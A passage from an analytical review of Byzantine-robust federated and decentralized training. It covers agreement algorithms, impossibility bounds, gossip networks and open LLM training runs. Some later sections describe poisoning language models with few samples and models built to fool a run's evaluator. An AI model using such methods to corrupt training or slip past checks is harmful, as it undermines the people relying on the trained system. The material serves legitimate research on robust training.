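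Cambus and colleagues mainly addressed accuracy. They replaced the mean with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of vectors and is less sensitive to outliers. In their hyperbox method, each client trims the extreme values in every coordinate, which leaves a box within the honest range. The client then finds the smallest box containing the geometric medians of all subsets of n − f received vectors, and moves to the midpoint of the overlap between the two boxes. This method reached 78.8% accuracy in the test where MDA failed. It reached 62% with two attackers, and it also failed when each client had at most two of the ten digits.

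The hyperbox method also needs only n > 3f in a network with bounded delays, compared with n > 4f for MDA. But the proven bound on its error, relative to the spread of the possible medians, grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, the bound is 2,000 times the spread, so the evidence for better accuracy comes from the experiments.

Melnyk's *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (2026) gives a faster method that keeps every output in the convex hull. Each node finds the region that must lie inside the hull whichever f vectors are Byzantine, then moves to the centre of the smallest ball enclosing that region. Each round shrinks the radius of the smallest ball containing the honest vectors to at most 0.707 times its previous value. The best earlier method had a factor of 0.935, measured on the diameter.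 A thousandfold reduction takes about 20 rounds at the new rate and 104 at the old one. However, the method still needs n > f(d + 2) in an asynchronous network, and local computation grows exponentially with the dimension, so it is no more practical for neural networks than its predecessors. *New Contraction Bounds for Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks* (Aab, Melnyk and Schmid, 2026) adapts the idea to networks whose connections change from round to round and whose nodes all follow the protocol, with a factor of about 0.816.

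Milentijević and Schmid (2026) make the most relevant improvement in resilience in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*. Their method's outputs may leave the convex hull but must stay within a fixed multiple of the radius of the smallest ball around the honest inputs. In an asynchronous network, the method needs only n > 4f, regardless of the number of parameters, and the multiple is 6.32, compared with the 11 they derive for MDA. They list MDA's threshold as n > 7f, probably because its diameter shrinks to four-fifths per round at that ratio, but the 2021 proof needs only n > 6f.

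The extra resilience makes convergence slower. Near the threshold, the radius may shrink to only 0.968 of its previous size in each round, so a thousandfold reduction could take over 200 rounds. The method also keeps nodes near the centre of the ball, whereas learning depends on staying near the average. If eight nodes are at 0 and one is at 1, the centre is 0.5 but the average is 0.11. For ten nodes and f = 1, Milentijević and Schmid's guarantee implies an averaging constant of about 2.8, four times MDA's 0.69. Their method is therefore most useful when n is between 4f and 6f, where MDA has no guarantee. It does not solve MDA's computational problem, since each node still has to consider every subset that leaves out up to f of the received vectors.

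## What no algorithm can achieve, and what that means for federated training

Both agreement algorithms leave an error proportional to K, the largest difference between honest nodes' gradients. A better algorithm could reduce this error but not remove it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved this in the Jungle paper with a short argument about what a node can infer from the messages it receives.

### When a node has no choice

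Suppose there are ten nodes and at most one is Byzantine. Each node waits for nine values, counting its own, because the tenth may never arrive. A node that holds 0 collects eight 0s and one 1. The 1 may have come from the Byzantine node, and the missing value may be a late 0 from an honest node. In that case all nine honest nodes started at 0, and averaging agreement requires them to output 0. The node cannot rule this case out, so it must output 0 whenever it collects these values, even if the 1 came from an honest node.

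El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the general rule quasi-unanimity. If a node hears from only q nodes, and q − f of them act like honest nodes with the same starting value, it must output that value. A larger C does not loosen this requirement, because C multiplies a diameter of zero. Strictly, the argument needs the node's own value to be among the matching ones, since a node knows its own value is honest.

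### The limit on accuracy

Now suppose seven honest nodes hold 0 and two hold 1. The Byzantine node behaves like an honest node that holds 0, and the adversary delays every message from one of the two nodes at 1. Each of the seven collects eight 0s and one 1, so it must output 0. The two nodes at 1 must finish close to the others, so the tighter the agreement, the closer the final honest average is to 0. The honest starting values had an average of 2/9 and a diameter of 1, so no asynchronous algorithm can have an averaging constant below 2/9, or about 0.22.

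For other numbers of nodes the same construction gives

C ≥ (h + 2f − q)/h

which is 2f/h when each node waits for q = h values. The adversary hides f honest nodes by delaying their messages, and another f honest nodes look Byzantine. If nodes wait for fewer values, the limit gets worse.

With ten nodes, MDA's proven constant of 0.69 is about three times the limit. The ratio falls to 1.5 when there are many nodes and nearly all are honest. For single numbers, the trimmed mean's error is at most 2f/h of the diameter, which matches the limit, so no algorithm can improve on it. The proof of the limit also uses single numbers, so the true limit for vectors may be higher.

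If all messages arrive within a known time, the limit falls to f/h. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state this in a footnote without a proof, but a similar example shows it. Suppose nine nodes report 0 and one reports 1. If the node reporting 1 is Byzantine, all the honest nodes started at 0 and must output 0. If one of the nodes reporting 0 is Byzantine, the honest average is 1/9, but the honest nodes at 0 have received the same values as in the first case, so they must still output 0.

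### Why fewer than a third can be Byzantine

Suppose a system has six nodes, two of them Byzantine. Two honest nodes hold 0 and the other two hold 1, and the adversary delays all messages between the two pairs. The Byzantine nodes behave like honest nodes holding 0 when they communicate with the first pair, and like honest nodes holding 1 when they communicate with the second. Each node can wait for only four values. Each node in the first pair collects four 0s and must output 0, because the two silent nodes may have crashed. The second pair must output 1 for the same reason, so the honest nodes never agree.

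This works whenever n ≤ 3f, because the honest nodes then split into two groups of at most f. In the paper's own proof, the Byzantine nodes send the same arbitrary value to everybody, and by quasi-unanimity all the honest nodes must adopt it. The theorem is sound, but that proof has a small gap because it applies quasi-unanimity to nodes whose own values may differ from the one they receive.

### What the limits cost in training

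Because learning and averaging agreement are equivalent, the accuracy limit applies to training too. If each node in the ten-node example has the loss ½(θ − x)², where x is the value it holds, then K is 1. The models end near θ = 0, where the gradient of the average loss has length 2/9, so an error of 0.22K remains. The gradients in this example contain no sampling noise, so neither more data nor longer training would reduce this error.

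The limit rises quickly with f. With ten nodes, it is 0.22K for one Byzantine node, 0.50K for two and 0.86K for three. A node that trains alone can guarantee K(h − 1)/h, which is also 0.86K when seven nodes are honest. The two values are equal whenever n = 3f + 1, so an asynchronous algorithm that tolerates as many Byzantine nodes as possible cannot guarantee a smaller gradient than isolated training.

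Participants may lose accuracy even if nobody attacks. Suppose all ten nodes are honest, eight at 0 and two at 1, and the message from one of the two is late. An algorithm that allows for one Byzantine node must output 0, although the average is 0.2. Setting f higher than necessary as a precaution therefore reduces accuracy, but the guarantee no longer holds if f is below the actual number of Byzantine nodes.

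### Why a trusted server does not help

El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that their accuracy limits for asynchronous training still apply when a trusted server runs the training. The server would receive the same nine values as a node and could not tell which came from honest nodes either. It can speed up training, because the nodes no longer need to bring their models together. But a group of hospitals would lower its worst-case limit on accuracy, from 0.22K to 0.11K, by waiting for every hospital to answer, not by putting a central authority in charge.

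An adversary who hacks a few hospitals rarely controls the network that delivers messages, but the ten-node example only needs one particular honest message to be late. The same harm can occur without any attack on the network if a federated system drops slow phones after a timeout and those phones belong to people whose data differ from everyone else's.

The harm in this example falls on the minority. Suppose the two nodes at 1 are hospitals that treat an unusual group of patients. With the model at 0, each has a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.30 if the model were at the honest average. For each of the seven other hospitals, the loss falls from 0.025 to zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that filtering outliers may discard "minorities with vastly diverging views" and leave the trade-off to future research. Their lower bound makes this concession more serious, because it means that no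 algorithm can avoid all of this harm if it must tolerate f Byzantine nodes and can use only the participants' messages.

### Later limits when data differ

The bound C·K is useless if K is infinite, and this can happen in very simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, give an example from least-squares regression in which one worker's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The difference grows without limit as θ does. They therefore replaced K with a condition that allows this:

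average of ‖∇L⁽ʲ⁾ − ∇L̄‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L̄‖²

The average is over the honest workers. G bounds the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer. Even with a trusted server and no delays, no algorithm can give any guarantee once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). Below that point, the squared length of the final gradient is, in the worst case, at least

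¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a final gradient shorter than 0.29G if B is zero, or 0.50G if B² is 2. If B² is 3, no guarantee is possible. Before this result, the known threshold with a trusted server was half of the workers being Byzantine, regardless of the data.

Allouah and colleagues also tested an extreme case. Each of the ten honest workers had images of only one handwritten digit, and the attackers reversed the sign of their gradients. All four aggregation rules they tried failed consistently once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This result fits the theory better than a threshold of one half would, but their predictions of the actual error became uninformative above that same fraction.

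Later researchers have mostly confirmed these limits and studied how close practical methods come to them. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) show that ordinary gradient descent with a good aggregation rule reaches the lower bound up to a constant factor, for losses with a single bowl-shaped valley. They also give a faster method, but its guarantee covers fewer attackers. If κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, the fraction of attackers tolerated in the worst case is on the order of 1/κ for gradient descent and 1/κ^1.5 for the faster method. When κ is 100, that is roughly 1% and 0.1%, ignoring constants.

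Popular aggregation rules can fall short of the optimum. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which El Mhamdi co-authored, measures a rule's worst squared error as a multiple of the variance of the honest vectors. This multiple is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, or 0.125 with ten workers and f = 1. For the version of Multi-Krum that averages n − f gradients, it is at least four times that minimum.

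### Sparse networks, privacy and scale

The Jungle paper assumes that every node can send messages to every other. In a gossip network, nodes exchange models only with their neighbours, so the total number of Byzantine nodes matters less than where they are. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) describes a network by two quantities. The first, b, is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has, if all links are weighted equally. The second, μ, measures how well the honest nodes are connected to one another and is small if the network has a bottleneck.

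No algorithm can guarantee an improvement for every network with given values of b and μ if 2b ≥ μ. When all nodes are connected to each other, μ is the number of honest nodes and b is f, so the condition for success becomes the familiar n > 3f. Ten honest nodes in a ring have a μ of only 0.38, while a single Byzantine neighbour makes 2b equal to 2. A guarantee based on b and μ alone therefore cannot cover this ring, although the theorem does not prove that the ring must fail.

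Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical rule that limits how far any neighbour can pull a node's model. It works whenever 4b < μ, which allows almost a fifth of the nodes to be Byzantine in a fully connected network. With 100 honest nodes, an earlier method was guaranteed to work only if no more than about 1% of nodes were Byzantine. They also designed an attack that pushes two weakly connected halves of the network apart. On handwritten digits, it disrupted three existing methods more than older attacks did, while their own rule held up well. These results assume that messages arrive on time.

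Privacy adds another difficulty, because robust aggregation usually has to compare individual gradients, which can reveal the data behind them. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids showing anyone the individual values by finding the median through a series of counts. For each parameter, small committees of participants securely count how many values are at or below a trial number, and they add random noise to the count. If more than half are at or below the trial number, the median is too, and the next trial number is lower. A Byzantine participant can lie, but it can only add zero or one to each count.

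Touat and colleagues tested GISKARD on networks of up to one million participants, with fewer than a quarter of them Byzantine. The busiest participant had to communicate nearly a thousand times less than with the closest competing method, which is strong evidence that robust aggregation can scale. But GISKARD assumes bounded delays and a system that verifies participants' identities. It also doesn't help honest minorities, because the median of seven 0s and two 1s is still 0.

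### Training runs open to strangers

All these methods rely on the assumption that the number of attackers is limited, which is hard to justify if anyone can join. Some recent language-model projects have nevertheless trained with unvetted participants. The largest, *Covenant-72B* (2026), trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant used eight data-centre GPUs, trained locally and occasionally sent a compressed summary of the changes to its model.

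*Covenant-72B* used a system called Gauntlet to deal with dishonest participants. According to *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), Gauntlet evaluates each participant's update, compares it with the others and pays in proportion to its usefulness. Its developers had first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model without registering or approving participants. Extra accounts are less of a threat under such a system because they earn nothing unless they contribute useful updates.

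This approach avoids the impossibility results by using information that their proofs exclude. In the ten-node example, nobody can tell whether a 0 or a 1 is the better answer. But in these runs, participants mainly contribute computing power towards a shared goal, and an evaluator can measure whether an update helps. Hospitals with different patients have no such neutral test, because an evaluator using data from typical patients would score an honest update from an unusual hospital poorly.

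Checks can also miss a well-designed attack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raised this objection to MOZI, an earlier decentralized method that filtered models partly by their performance. An attacker can build a model that does well on the evaluator's data and badly elsewhere. Gauntlet could have the same weakness. A successful training run does not rule it out, because the run may not have faced such an attack.

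*Agora* (2026) describes another open run, in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, and a few operator-owned machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference despite node failures. This is good evidence that such training can tolerate machines that drop out, which is much easier than tolerating machines that send false information.

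### From nodes to users' data

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) uses these limits to argue for a much broader claim, that no one can make large models both highly accurate and secure. The paper treats each user whose data enter the training set as a node, so the gradient is an average over users, some of whom are malicious.

Their theorem concerns N users, f of them malicious, whose vectors have length at most R. Suppose the vectors lie on a line, with N − f at −R and f at R. If the users at R are malicious, the honest average is −R. If f of the users at −R are malicious instead, the honest average is −R + 2fR/(N − f). A trainer cannot tell these cases apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least fR/(N − f) in one of them. As a fraction of the diameter, this error is half the f/h limit, because the estimate can lie between the two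 averages, while quasi-unanimity forces a node to choose one of them.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the result with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. The squared error then cannot be less than about a million, so the error has a length of at least about 1,000. This is 0.1% of R, which they assume is the square root of the number of parameters, or a million. The number of parameters affects the result only through this assumed size of the vectors. A larger share of malicious users would matter more, and they consider one in a thousand very optimistic, noting that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. If a tenth of the users were malicious, the error would be at least 11% of R.

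Users of an ordinary AI service supply text and cannot send arbitrary gradients, but this does not stop the lower bound from extending from nodes to users' data. The malicious users in the bound send only vectors that honest users might also have sent, so an attacker could produce them by writing text that some honest person might have written. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead rely on an earlier proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as malicious gradients. That proof covers only personalized linear and logistic regression, under assumptions, such as convexity, that neural networks do not satisfy.

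Another weakness in the argument is that the theorem describes the worst case, in which honest users differ as much as the bound on their vectors allows and the trainer knows nothing about where the data came from. Developers can choose sources they trust. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that trustworthy text is too scarce, since English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words while a billion users might write 10¹⁵ words in a decade. This is a reason to expect careful selection to reduce accuracy, but it does not show by how much.

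Second, being close to the average honest user is a poor definition of safety. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that many honest users write hate speech and misinformation, so a model could match the honest average perfectly and still be harmful. Developers also deliberately train models further to move them away from that average. They object, fairly, that such fixes come without guarantees, but this doesn't prove that the fixes can't work. Their conclusion that large models are "bound to be dangerous" therefore goes well beyond the theorem.

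Experiments on poisoning may be a better reason for concern. Bareilles and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can poison a language model with a nearly constant number of samples, regardless of the training set's size. In a very large training set, those samples would be such a small share of the data that the error given by the theorem would be negligible, yet the attack could still succeed.
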